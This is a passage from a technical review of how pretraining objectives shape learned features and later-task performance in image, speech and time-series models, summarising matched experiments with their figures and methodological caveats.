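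One of their curves comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Its reconstructions kept improving, but from about epoch 40 the classifiers trained on its features got worse. In a setup of this kind, the mismatch between reconstruction and classification averaged 11% over training, but using the final network instead of the best earlier version lowered accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points. The average mismatch fell to 0.25% when the compressed representation was four times larger. It fell to 3.9% when a three-layer network replaced the linear classifier, so the linear classifier was missing some information that the features still held.

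The mismatch was far larger when the pretraining task did not require the network to keep information that the later task needed. Stuhr and Brauer trained a network to recognise how far a picture had been rotated, using computer-generated scenes with a single coloured object. By the end of pretraining, the network's accuracy at identifying the object's hue had fallen 60 points from its peak, compared with 0.2 points for the object's shape. The loss on hue was lowest before any pretraining, so this is also negative transfer.

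A second experiment on the same scenes closely resembles the earlier theoretical example of an encoder that loses colour. In contrastive learning, researchers often recolour images at random and treat the recoloured versions as matching. Accuracy on the object's hue ended 6.5 points below its peak with this recolouring and did not drop without it.

### Masked prediction, contrastive learning and the later task

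All nine losses in the ResNet-50 experiment used the same labels. Objectives that need no labels differ more in what they reward, and which one works best depends heavily on the later task.

In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) pretrained the same image encoder with seven objectives, each for 80,000 updates on the same collection of human-action videos. They then froze the features and trained small task-specific networks on them. The contrastive-style method, DINOv2, trains a network to assign different crops of an image to the same group. MAE, a form of masked prediction, restores the pixels of hidden patches in single images or video. I-JEPA also hides parts of an image but predicts another network's features for the hidden area.

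| Pretraining | ImageNet categories | Labelling every pixel (overlap score) | Camera rotation | Tracking points in video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2% | 25.0 | 45.2% | 66.0 |
| I-JEPA | 48.3% | 14.3 | 39.0% | 66.4 |
| MAE on images | 42.7% | 10.2 | 86.2% | 70.3 |
| MAE on video | 23.6% | 4.4 | 90.7% | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 and MAE on video | 62.7% | 25.7 | 81.6% | 65.7 |

DINOv2 was much better at recognising objects, while MAE was much better at working out how a camera had turned between frames. This is presumably because DINOv2 trains a network to give different crops of an image similar features, whereas MAE trains it to restore pixels, which depends on exactly where things are. I-JEPA's results suggest that masking doesn't explain MAE's advantage on rotation, since I-JEPA also uses masking but did worst of all on that task, and came second to DINOv2 on every image task. A method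 that removed noise from pixels, with no masking, reached 84.7% on rotation. The prediction target therefore seems to matter more than masking.

Combining DINOv2 with video MAE kept the strong object recognition and recovered most of the accuracy on rotation, though tracking got slightly worse. Much of the geometric information was in a separate module that combines frames. When Englert and Dubbelman removed it, accuracy on rotation fell from 81.6% to 53.3%.

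This comparison does not establish a general ranking of masked and contrastive methods. The study matches the number of updates but not the amount of computation, and DINOv2 includes a masked component. MAE also keeps improving with much longer training, so the short schedule probably understates its performance.

Masked prediction does better with full fine-tuning than these frozen results suggest. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two networks with the same architecture, one pretrained on ImageNet's labels and the other on restoring hidden pixels. The masked network did better on iNaturalist, which has more than 8,000 categories of living things (79.6% against 77.7%), and on a set of 500 bird species (83.7% against 81.8%). It was also clearly better at estimating body poses and distances. But on seven other datasets, including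 some whose categories ImageNet covers well, it averaged 86.1% against 89.7% for the network pretrained on labels.

Those gaps survived fine-tuning, unlike most of the gaps between the nine losses. But the comparison is less tightly matched, because one network learned from labels and the other didn't. It also bears on contrastive learning only indirectly, although Xie and colleagues found that a contrastive network resembled the label-trained one in how it combined parts of an image. In the last three layers of both, the components that select which parts to combine nearly all selected the same ones, while in the masked network their selections stayed varied. Removing the last two to eight layers from a label-trained network before fine-tuning improved its estimates of body pose, which also suggests that the last layers are the most specialised for the pretraining task.

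*Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) compares nine pretraining objectives for chest X-rays, using the same architecture and the same 100,000 studies for each. The encoder was frozen for every later task. Global objectives link a whole image to its report, while local ones link a region, such as the left lung, to a phrase. Local objectives gave the best results for locating abnormalities, and global objectives were slightly better for classifying diseases. Among global objectives, captioning (training the network to write the report) worked better than contrastive matching, but among local objectives contrastive matching was better on most tasks.

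In the study, the local objectives' advantage in locating abnormalities may not come from the loss alone, because they also used boxes marking where each structure is and the global objectives did not.

### Pretraining on irrelevant pictures

The choice of images can matter even when the loss stays the same. Liu, Han and colleagues (*Task-Customized Self-Supervised Pre-training with Scalable Dynamic Routing*, 2022) split ImageNet into one part with mostly inanimate objects and another with mostly plants and animals. They pretrained one network on each part and a third on the whole dataset, using a method that matches two altered versions of the same image. All three trained for the same number of epochs, so the network trained on the full dataset processed more images and received more updates.

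Even so, only five of eleven later tasks did best with full ImageNet. Pretraining on objects alone was best for aircraft, cars and scenes, and it beat the full dataset by 7.8 points on scenes. Pretraining on living things alone was best for flowers, pets and food. The paper calls this negative transfer, although it compares full ImageNet with narrower pretraining rather than with no pretraining. As a remedy, the team trained 256 overlapping subnetworks on different clusters of images and chose the best one for each task, which raised average accuracy from 72.9% to 75.3%.

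In *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, Yang, Huang and Wei (2023) examined whether pretraining harms the classification of individual images. On a dataset of bird species, a network trained from scratch correctly classified 3.08% of the test images that a fine-tuned network got wrong. They think this is partly because pretraining on ImageNet's broader categories did little to teach the network details such as the colour of a bird's neck. They also suspect that the network learned misleading associations in pretraining, such as one between a bird feeder and the wrong species.

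Their examples are plausible, but 3.08% isn't much evidence of harm, because any two networks make some different mistakes. Kornblith and colleagues found that even their most similar pair of networks gave different answers on 13.9% of ImageNet's validation images. A fairer test would compare the 3.08% with the disagreement between two networks both trained from scratch.

### Image encoders in language models

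Many current language models that accept images get their visual features from a separately pretrained encoder. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, tested whether that pretraining is worth the computation it requires. They trained every part themselves on common data and fixed the total computation, including the encoder's pretraining. The control was an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model.

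The study compared four pretraining objectives. MetaCLIP uses a contrastive loss to match images with captions, WebSSL trains on images alone, following DINOv2, and Cap and CapPa are two forms of captioning. The joint training that followed also updated the encoders. The scores below are averages over 16 visual question-answering tests, for language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

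| Encoder | ImageNet probe before joint training | Image questions, 1.7 billion | Image questions, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | – | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| WebSSL | 61.5% | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| Cap | 72.0% | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 73.0% | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| CapPa | 69.6% | 47.2 | not tested |

With the smaller language model, all four pretrained encoders ended within two points of the one trained from scratch. The probe predicted the final scores poorly, since WebSSL had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet and the highest final score. Keeping MetaCLIP frozen during joint training lowered its score from 47.5 to 45.5. As with ResNet-50, the pretraining objective matters less in these much larger models once all the weights can change.

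The encoder trained from scratch clearly outperformed the pretrained ones with the larger language model, but this doesn't show that pretraining damaged them. Encoder pretraining used about 27% of the total computation with the larger model, compared with 15% with the smaller one. Brown and colleagues found that the smaller model's scores fell when encoder pretraining used more than 15%, presumably because less computation was left for joint training.

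They therefore ran another test that did not count encoder pretraining toward the training budget and gave every model the same joint training. Lengthening MetaCLIP's pretraining more than sixfold raised its probe accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%, but its score on image questions fell from 43.2 to 41.6. An encoder with no pretraining scored 43.5. The decline is small and not steady, so it is only weak evidence of objective mismatch. Still, better object recognition before joint training did not improve the final score on image questions.

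The order of training had a larger effect than the encoder's objective. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues kept the total computation and the number of image-text examples fixed, and varied only the point at which images first appeared. A model that saw images from the first update scored 42.5 on image questions, compared with 35.0 when the first 25% of training was text alone and 34.4 when the first 75% was. Scores on text tasks stayed about the same.

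Something about the initial text-only stage seems to have made the model learn less from the same images. A late start also leaves fewer updates for the images, but that probably isn't the main cause, because starting after 75% of training wasn't much worse than starting after 25%. Every model was fine-tuned for three epochs on a large set of image questions and answers before these tests, but this didn't close the gap.

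## Speech models: what was said versus who said it

A recording of someone saying "I loved this film" carries the words, the speaker's voice and some sign of their mood. A transcription system should ignore the voice, and a speaker-recognition system should ignore the words. Anyone can say any sentence, so words and voice vary almost independently, like shape and colour in the circles-and-squares example. Researchers can therefore measure how well one pretrained network's features serve both tasks on the same audio.

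### How HuBERT learns from masked audio

HuBERT, a widely used speech model from Meta, learns by masked prediction, but it doesn't restore the hidden sound. It predicts labels that an algorithm has made from unlabelled audio. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut each recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and describe the spectrum of each frame with a few dozen numbers.
2. Sort the frames into 100 clusters of similar sounds, and use the number of each frame's cluster as its label.
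3. Hide stretches of the audio, and train a network to predict the labels of the hidden frames from the sound around them.
4. Sort the features from a middle layer of that network into 500 new clusters, and train a new network from random weights to predict these better labels.

An older model, wav2vec 2.0, also predicts labels for hidden frames, but with a contrastive loss. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, write both losses in one form:

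$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,e_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,e_{c'})/\tau}}$$

Here $x$ is the network's output for a hidden frame, $e_c$ is a learned vector for the correct label $c$, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant. For HuBERT, the set $C$ contains every label. For wav2vec 2.0, it contains the correct label and a sample of labels from other hidden frames in the same recording. These candidates all come from one voice, so knowing the speaker shouldn't help much in choosing between them. This is a reason to expect wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss to discard more speaker information than HuBERT's loss.

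### The labels matter more than the form of the loss

Huo and Dunbar tested this by putting the contrastive loss into HuBERT and changing nothing else. They trained both versions for two rounds on the same 960 hours of English audiobooks, with 250,000 updates per round. They measured how strongly weighted sums of each layer's features correlated with the identity of the phoneme (a basic speech sound), the word and the speaker.

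The choice of labels had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. With first-round labels, the correlation with words peaked at about 0.6 in the middle layers and fell almost to its starting level by the last layer. With second-round labels, it peaked at about 0.66 and stayed much higher through the last layer. Speaker information, by contrast, was highest in the final layers after the first round and dropped sharply there after the second. A third round of HuBERT training raised word information and lowered speaker information again. The extra training time doesn't explain these changes, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 updates still resembled the first-round networks.

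The paper's title uses "training objective" to mean only the form of the loss. The labels are also part of the objective, because they determine what the network is rewarded for, so the experiment is evidence that the labels matter much more than the form of the loss. Huo and Dunbar suggest that each round of clustering keeps whatever the previous network emphasised, and the next network emphasises it further. The first labels already favour content, because the spectral description they are based on leaves out much of what distinguishes voices. The result covers only networks of about 90 million parameters and these three kinds of information.

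A second matched comparison supports the claim about words. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six networks on the same 831 hours of Dutch. First-round HuBERT again resembled wav2vec 2.0, while second-round HuBERT kept phonemes and word forms readable into its last layers. It also represented linguistic structure better than the first-round networks that had supplied its labels. All the test recordings came from one man, so differences between voices couldn't be mistaken for differences between words, but the study also couldn't measure speaker information.

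Even small changes to the labels can have a lasting effect. S-JEPA, a newer speech model, learns from labels that give each frame a probability for each of 100 clusters. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the most likely cluster and its probability but shuffled the smaller probabilities among the other clusters. After 10,000 updates, phonemes were harder to read from the shuffled run's features in all three pairs of runs, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. The team trained one pair for another 100,000 updates without shuffling, and the gap was still 1.77 points. This later result comes from only one pair, and S-JEPA makes new labels from its own features in this phase, so an early difference can reinforce itself.

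### Does content displace the speaker?

An earlier experiment varied how strongly masked prediction shaped the network. In *Analysing the Masked Predictive Coding Training Criterion*, Yadav, Sitaram and Shah (2023) trained one HuBERT with the loss at the final layer only, and others with the loss at three depths, the lowest of them 40%, 60% or 80% of the way up the network. For the later tasks, they froze the features and learned a separate weighted mix of layers for each task.

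| Where the loss applied | Phoneme error | Word error | Speakers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 5.07% | 6.82% | 84.6% |
| Three depths, lowest at 80% | 4.35% | 6.80% | 84.3% |
| Three depths, lowest at 60% | 4.26% | 6.21% | 82.7% |
| Three depths, lowest at 40% | 4.25% | 5.98% | 78.8% |
| 18 layers, final layer only | 4.23% | 6.29% | 81.5% |
| 18 layers, lowest at 40% | 3.89% | 5.21% | 83.1% |

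In the 12-layer networks, applying the loss to more of the lower layers improved transcription and made speakers harder to identify. Yadav and colleagues conclude that masked prediction directly rewards content, while speaker information is a by-product that this loss can't control. The first row isn't fully comparable with the others, because its network learned from 100 labels and the others learned from three sets of up to 500. The networks in the next three rows used the same sets of labels and show the same trend.

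The 18-layer networks fit this pattern less well. The extra losses improved both transcription and speaker identification, and the error in checking whether two recordings had the same speaker fell from 6.52% to 4.04%. Of the three speaker tasks, only working out who spoke when got worse. A trade-off between content and speaker therefore isn't inevitable. One reason may be that the networks represent the two largely separately. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) found that wav2vec 2.0 encodes phonemes and speakers along largely perpendicular directions.

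### Training on whole recordings

Speaker recognition models are trained to produce one vector for a whole recording, whereas HuBERT's training has a label for every frame. One version of this training uses DINO, the predecessor of the image method DINOv2. It takes several segments from one recording, adds different noise and echo to each, and trains a network to give them similar outputs. The segments have the same speaker but mostly different words, so by the theory of matching inputs, the network should keep the voice and has little reason to keep the words.

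*What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with HuBERT and Microsoft's speech model WavLM, again using frozen features.

| Model | Parameters | Hours of audio | Speakers identified | Phoneme error | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 94 million | 960 | 66.6% | 5.7% | 65.1% |
| WavLM Base | 94 million | 960 | 62.2% | 5.6% | 64.9% |
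| WavLM Base+ | 94 million | 94,000 | 72.3% | 4.4% | 68.4% |
| WavLM Large | 315 million | 94,000 | 92.9% | 4.3% | 69.3% |
| DINO speaker model | 15 million | 2,300 | 97.6% | 33.8% | 59.8% |
| Speaker model trained on labels | 15 million | 2,300 | 98.5% | 34.1% | 60.4% |

The speaker models were the best at identifying speakers but made several times as many phoneme errors as HuBERT and WavLM. They still kept some information about the words, since their phoneme error was lower than the 96.9% from a plain description of the spectrum. They also differ greatly from HuBERT and WavLM in size, data and architecture, so the gaps can't be attributed to the objective alone. The models in the last two rows differ only in objective, and this made little difference to their phoneme errors. It mattered more for recognising what a person wanted from a spoken command, where DINO scored 88.5% and training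 on speaker labels scored 84.1%.

### Which layers hold what

Transcription and speaker tasks usually rely on different layers of the same network. In WavLM Large, Ashihara and colleagues found that speaker tasks relied mostly on the first 12 of 24 layers, and phoneme and meaning tasks on later ones. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on each layer of 11 speech models. Pitch was easiest to read in the first few layers of every model. The best layer for identifying speakers varied much more, from the first main layer's input in HuBERT Base to layer 19 of 24 in the large wav2vec 2.0.

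In several large models, the probe's accuracy at identifying speakers dipped in the middle layers and rose again later. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so by the data-processing inequality a later layer can't contain more information about the speaker than an earlier one. If the dip is real, the middle layers must have held the information in a form the probe couldn't detect. The probe used an average over the whole recording, and averaging may have removed that information.

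### WavLM's overlapping speech

WavLM's developers changed HuBERT's pretraining to suit particular later tasks. Meghanani and Hain (2024) explain in *LASER* that systems for separating overlapping voices did only slightly better when built on HuBERT than when trained from scratch. HuBERT had learned from audiobooks with one reader at a time. WavLM's pretraining mixes other speech or noise into some recordings, and the network must still predict the labels of the original recording, so it has to work out which sounds belong to which source.

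It is less clear that this helps with single voices. HuBERT Base and WavLM Base are the same size and were trained on the same data. Ashihara and colleagues found HuBERT slightly better at identifying speakers, while Chiu and colleagues found WavLM better, by 80.5% to 75.0% on a test of only 200 recordings. Bigger versions of WavLM have a larger lead, but they were also trained on far more data. Neither study tested overlapping voices, where the change should matter most.

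### Shifting the balance after pretraining

Several teams have tried to make HuBERT's features favour content more strongly, using only unlabelled audio. *ContentVec* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ran another round of HuBERT training with three changes. It converted every recording to the same voice before making the labels. It also altered the pitch and resonance of each recording in two different ways and used a contrastive loss to make the features of both versions alike. Finally, it gave the part of the network that predicts labels a separate description of the speaker, so the features didn't have to include one.

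*Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (Chang, Liu and Glass, 2023) introduces Spin, which takes much less compute because it trains only HuBERT's last two layers. Spin alters the voice in a recording, sorts the frames of the original and altered versions into learned categories, and trains the network to predict each version's categories from the other.

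*SCORE* (Meghanani and Hain, 2024) changes speed and pitch instead, and trains the last two layers to match the features of a frozen copy of the model. Their later method, LASER, drops the frozen copy and adds a loss term that pushes apart features from different moments. Without that term, the network could make both versions of a recording match by giving every frame the same features.

| Method | Extra training | Phoneme error | Word error | Speaker identification |
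|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContentVec | 19 hours on 36 GPUs | 5.2% to 4.9% | 6.5% to 5.7% | Lower by up to 36% |
| Spin | 45 minutes on one GPU | 5.41% to 4.39% | 6.42% to 6.34% | About 10% in the last layer |
| SCORE | Under 5 hours on one GPU | 5.02% to 4.84% | 6.42% to 6.35% | 64.8% to 62.6% in the last layer |
| LASER | Under 3 hours on one GPU | 5.02% to 4.61% | 6.42% to 6.18% | Not reported |

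The starting errors differ because the teams used different HuBERT baselines; ContentVec's was retrained for the comparison. SCORE improved phoneme recognition while leaving speaker information almost intact, so improving content features doesn't require removing it.

### Removed, or only less prominent?

Chang and colleagues' own probe results contradict their claim that Spin successfully removes speaker identity. The probe picks the correct speaker out of 1,251 with 10% accuracy, over a hundred times better than the roughly 0.08% expected from guessing. Spin also leaves the first ten layers unchanged, and anyone with the model can identify the speaker from those.

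Another method also removes only part of the speaker information. In *Eta-WavLM*, Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025) use a separate speaker-recognition model to predict WavLM's features, then subtract the prediction. They call the result speaker-independent, but a classifier could still identify which of ten speakers was talking 55.7% of the time, down from 82.3% before the subtraction.

Even a probe that did no better than guessing wouldn't prove that the information was gone, since a stronger probe might find it. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) found that nonlinear probes consistently recovered demographic information, especially about age, that linear probes missed. This is a reason for caution about *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability* (Li, Zhu and Li, 2025), which cut a measure of leftover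 speaker information from 18.82% to nearly zero but used the same attribution method to choose which features to suppress and to measure what was left.

Ordinary fine-tuning also hides some speaker information unintentionally. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, fine-tuned the same models either to transcribe speech or to identify speakers. After training on transcription, gender and age became much harder to detect in the later layers, but dialect and whether someone was a native speaker did not. The team suggests that transcription requires information about dialect because dialect affects how people pronounce words. Their first probes had misleadingly good scores because they had partly memorised which group each training speaker belonged to, and they did far worse on new speakers.

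Speaker information would count as removed in the stronger sense only if speaker recognition stayed poor after further training. The ContentVec, Spin, SCORE and LASER papers report no such test, and it would need care because results can depend on the random seed. In *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine speech models to identify speakers, using eight recipes that differed in which layers they trained and which features they used. With one recipe, HuBERT Base scored below 0.1% in two runs and 83.0% in a third that differed only in its random seed. The first two runs alone might have suggested that HuBERT encoded no information about speakers.

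Zhou and colleagues take such swings as a sign that fine-tuning mostly elicits what a model already has. That is plausible, but they didn't train the same networks from scratch, so they can't say how much of the ability came from the labelled recordings. Fine-tuning also didn't even out the speech models, though it did so for most of the image losses. In the main set of runs, HuBERT Base reached 87.5% and WavLM Base 72.4%, each with its best recipe, a wider gap than Ashihara and colleagues found with frozen features. Zhou and colleagues used the same standard training settings for every model, so better tuning might have closed the gap.

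## Time-series models: when pretraining helps and when it hurts

Most of the speech experiments compared pretrained networks with one another, so they couldn't show how much pretraining had contributed. Research on time series, such as hourly electricity use or readings from a spacecraft, provides a more direct test. Major and colleagues paired every pretrained network with an identical one without pretraining. Pretraining usually improved anomaly detection and sometimes improved classification, but it usually made forecasts worse.

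### Seven methods on one network

All seven methods trained the same eight-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The pretraining data were about 680,000 stretches of real measurements from the Monash repository, a public collection of data from finance, weather, energy and other fields. Each stretch has 336 time steps, which the network receives in patches of 16.

| Method | What the network learns to do |
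|---|---|
| MAE | Restore hidden patches |
| NTP | Predict the next six patches from the 21 before them |
| Diffusion | Remove noise from a patch, given the clean patches before it |
| SoftCLT | Match overlapping crops of one series and tell them from other series (contrastive) |
| DINO | Give altered versions of a series similar outputs |
| JEPA | Predict the features of hidden patches instead of their values |
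| LeJEPA | Give two altered versions the same features, while keeping features spread out in all directions |

The team tested each network on up to seven forecasting datasets, nine classification datasets (such as recognising gestures or spoken digits) and five anomaly-detection datasets. The next table shows how often a pretrained network beat its control across all pairs of method and dataset. If pretraining made no difference, the pretrained networks would win about half the time. The small nonlinear head is a network with one hidden layer that replaces the linear probe on the frozen features.

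| Task and measure | Linear probe | Small nonlinear head | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, squared error | 9 of 49 (18%) | 11 of 35 (31%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Classification, accuracy | 29 of 63 (46%) | 25 of 63 (40%) | 42 of 63 (67%) |
| Anomalies, point-adjusted score | 19 of 35 (54%) | 26 of 35 (74%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Anomalies, event-wise score | 33 of 35 (94%) | 34 of 35 (97%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |
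| Anomalies, affiliation score | 19 of 35 (54%) | 29 of 35 (83%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |

The three forecasting wins after fine-tuning were all on weather data, and none reduced the squared error by more than 0.002, from 0.230. NTP's results are the most surprising because its pretraining task was forecasting. On ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from power-grid equipment, its error after fine-tuning was 0.470, compared with 0.415 for the same network trained from scratch.

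Part of the problem was the pretraining data. Pretraining on each forecasting dataset's own training portion instead of Monash lowered linear-probe errors in 34 of 49 comparisons. NTP's error on road traffic fell from 0.445 to 0.410, below the control's 0.435. But random features still had lower error in 34 of the 49 comparisons overall, presumably because an untrained network passes on much of the recent signal, and a weighted sum of recent values is already a decent forecast.

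### What the anomaly scores measure

To detect anomalies, the researchers trained a small head to reconstruct normal data from the network's features, then flagged the time steps with the largest reconstruction errors. All three detection scores combine the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that were correct. The point-adjusted score is lenient because flagging a single step counts as finding the whole anomaly. The event-wise score counts each anomaly once, however long it lasts, and the affiliation score measures how close in time the alarms are to real anomalies.

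Pretraining helped with anomaly detection more often than not, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the score and the control. On one set of spacecraft readings, a linear probe on JEPA's features reached 56.9% against 15.6% for random features under the point-adjusted score, but only 12.2% against 7.3% under the event-wise score. The point-adjusted gap also shrank, to 57.3% against 49.4%, once the control could train all its weights. On data from a water-treatment plant, JEPA and LeJEPA did worse than random features, at about 3% against 11.8%.

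### Why LeJEPA classifies well and forecasts badly

LeJEPA was the strongest classifier with a linear probe. On a hand-gesture dataset, it scored 71.7%, compared with 36.6% for random features. In forecasting, it did worse than random features on all seven datasets, and on road traffic its error was nearly twice as large (0.848 against 0.435).

LeJEPA led on five classification datasets before fine-tuning but only two afterward. Other methods caught up, and LeJEPA also got worse on one dataset, a two-class task based on brain recordings. Its accuracy there fell from 61.7% with a linear probe to 51.7% after fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, while DINO's rose from 51.8% to 65.7%. All the networks used the same fine-tuning settings, which may have suited some better than others.

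Major and colleagues hypothesize that LeJEPA forecasts poorly because one term in its loss spreads features evenly in all directions, which separates classes well but discards the moment-to-moment continuity that forecasts need. To test this, they varied the term's weight over a 25-fold range. At every setting, LeJEPA classified better than random features on average but forecast worse than them on all five datasets tested. This confirms the pattern but doesn't identify its cause. Removing the term would be more informative, but without it the network gave every input the same features and became useless for both tasks.

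LeJEPA's training to ignore noise-like variation doesn't explain its poor forecasting, because replacing the noise with three other ways of altering the series gave errors between 0.606 and 0.682 on ETTh1, compared with 0.611 in the matching run with noise. Learning to ignore alterations of any kind might still do some harm, although DINO learns this too and its error was only 0.444. Doubling LeJEPA's pretraining raised its forecasting error on all seven datasets, which looks like objective mismatch.

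### How the choice of head changes the verdict

Whether diffusion pretraining helped depended on how the researchers used the features. On the five datasets where the team tried every approach, diffusion features beat random ones on only two with a linear head. With a small nonlinear head, they beat random features on all five and had the lowest error of any method on four, so they evidently contained useful information that the linear head couldn't extract. After full fine-tuning, the diffusion-pretrained model had higher error than a model trained from scratch on four of the five.

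On ETTh1, diffusion's error was 0.433 with the linear head, 0.420 with the nonlinear head and 0.441 after fine-tuning, while the controls had 0.414, 0.425 and 0.415. Diffusion had a lower error than the control with the nonlinear head partly because that head made the control worse. The lowest error on this dataset came from random features with a linear head. Diffusion's best result was clearly better than the best control only on ETTh2, a companion to ETTh1 (0.334 against 0.350).

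### When kinds of data interfere

Mixing very different series in pretraining can also do harm, as Ding, Mittal and Gopal argue in *Delphyne* (2025). Delphyne is a forecasting model for financial and other series, developed by researchers at Bloomberg and Carnegie Mellon University. Their simplest example uses two artificial kinds of series. One is a noisy wave whose height changes over time:

$$x_t = \left(\frac{d\,t}{T} - c\right)\sin(at+b) + \text{noise}$$

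Here $T$ is the length of the series. A model that estimates $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ from the first values can forecast the next ones fairly well. The other kind, GARCH, imitates financial returns. Its values vary randomly around zero, and recent values can be used to predict only the likely size of the next swing.

The team trained one model on waves, one on GARCH series and one on an equal mixture. Given 32 earlier values, the wave model had a loss of −0.133 on waves and the mixed model had a loss of −0.073, where lower is better. On GARCH series, the GARCH model had a loss of 0.088 and the mixed model had a loss of 0.118. The mixed model did worse on both, but perhaps only because it had half as much training data of each kind.

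A second test rules out that explanation for the waves, because it used no neural network. The researchers gave a statistical model the formulas for both processes and calculated which process and parameters best explained the values so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a series has a 90% probability of being a wave that will reach 0.8 next and a 10% probability of being a GARCH series, whose average is zero. The best forecast is then $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.72$, which is too low if the series is a wave. On wave data, the model that allowed for both processes had a squared error of 0.1127, and the one that allowed only for waves had 0.1058. Allowing for more kinds of series thus makes forecasts slightly less accurate whenever the data so far don't show which kind it is.

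If this is the main source of harm, fine-tuning should repair it quickly, because fine-tuning establishes which kind of series the model must forecast. Delphyne's results fit this prediction. A version with 15% financial data in its pretraining forecast ETTh2 worse than a version without, but the two did about equally well after fine-tuning. On ETTh1, however, the version with financial data was clearly better at forecasting 720 steps ahead, even before fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues call the harm negative transfer, but, as with the split ImageNet data, they compare broader pretraining only with narrower pretraining. These experiments also keep the loss fixed and change only the data.

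### Reusing a language model's weights

Pretraining on text can help with forecasting too, at least at first. Roger and colleagues built a forecaster from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters. They divided the range of each series into 1,024 bins and treated each bin as a token. A network that started from random weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same error. Even when the researchers trained only the language model's input and output layers and froze the rest, it reached a given error 2.3 times faster than a randomly initialized network with all its layers trained. Language pretraining gave the forecaster a large early advantage, but most of it had disappeared by the end of training.

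To see which patterns the language model had already learned, they fed it Wikipedia text and used one weighted sum to reduce its internal features at each token to a single number. They adjusted the weights in the sum until the resulting curves resembled real time series. When each of the curves from 1,920 texts was matched to its closest real series, the matches covered 686 different series. The number fell to 54 with random network weights, and to 4 with the pretrained network but random tokens. So the pretrained features already contained varied patterns that resemble real series, but meaningful text was needed for them to appear.

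The patterns had some predictive value. The team matched the first half of each of 500 real series to the most similar curve from text, then used the rest of that curve as the forecast. The average squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last value. Repeating the last value is a weak baseline, but it still did better in 63% of cases.

Fine-tuning on time series also badly damaged the model's ability to predict text. The experiments cover one model, one collection of series and one way of turning numbers into tokens. Roger and colleagues describe earlier studies as contradictory. Some found little benefit from language pretraining, while others, including a large evaluation from 2026, found that it helped when data were scarce or the new series differed from the training data. A head start that fades with training could explain much of this disagreement.

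### Forecasting without task training

Large pretrained forecasters can do well on a new dataset without training on it (zero-shot forecasting). This seems to conflict with the poor forecasting results from Major and colleagues. Ding and colleagues compiled zero-shot errors for three such models: IBM's TTM, Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM. The table lists these errors alongside those of PatchTST, a network trained on each dataset, and of Major and colleagues' random features with a trained linear head.

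| Dataset | TTM, zero-shot | Moirai, zero-shot | TimesFM, zero-shot | PatchTST, trained | Random features, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.402 | 0.434 | 0.476 | 0.413 | 0.414 |
| ETTh2 | 0.327 | 0.346 | 0.404 | 0.330 | 0.350 |
| ETTm1 | 0.338 | 0.382 | 0.420 | 0.351 | 0.356 |
| ETTm2 | 0.264 | 0.272 | 0.350 | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Electricity | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.172 |
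| Weather | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.226 | 0.248 |

TTM beat PatchTST on four of the six datasets without any task training, so it learned a good deal about forecasting during pretraining. But random features with a trained head beat Moirai on four of the six and TimesFM on a slightly different four. The last column comes from another study with different settings, so small differences from the other columns mean little.

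Major and colleagues reply that zero-shot tests give the pretrained model an advantage, because the models without pretraining aren't trained on the new dataset either. Such tests are informative for someone who has no training data, but they don't show whether pretraining still helps once training data are available. To find out, one would have to train TTM's architecture from scratch on each dataset and compare it with a fine-tuned TTM.

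Zero-shot results are also a poor guide to results after fine-tuning. *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (Yao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten pretrained forecasters on ten datasets before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.16 for short forecasts, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.28 for long ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

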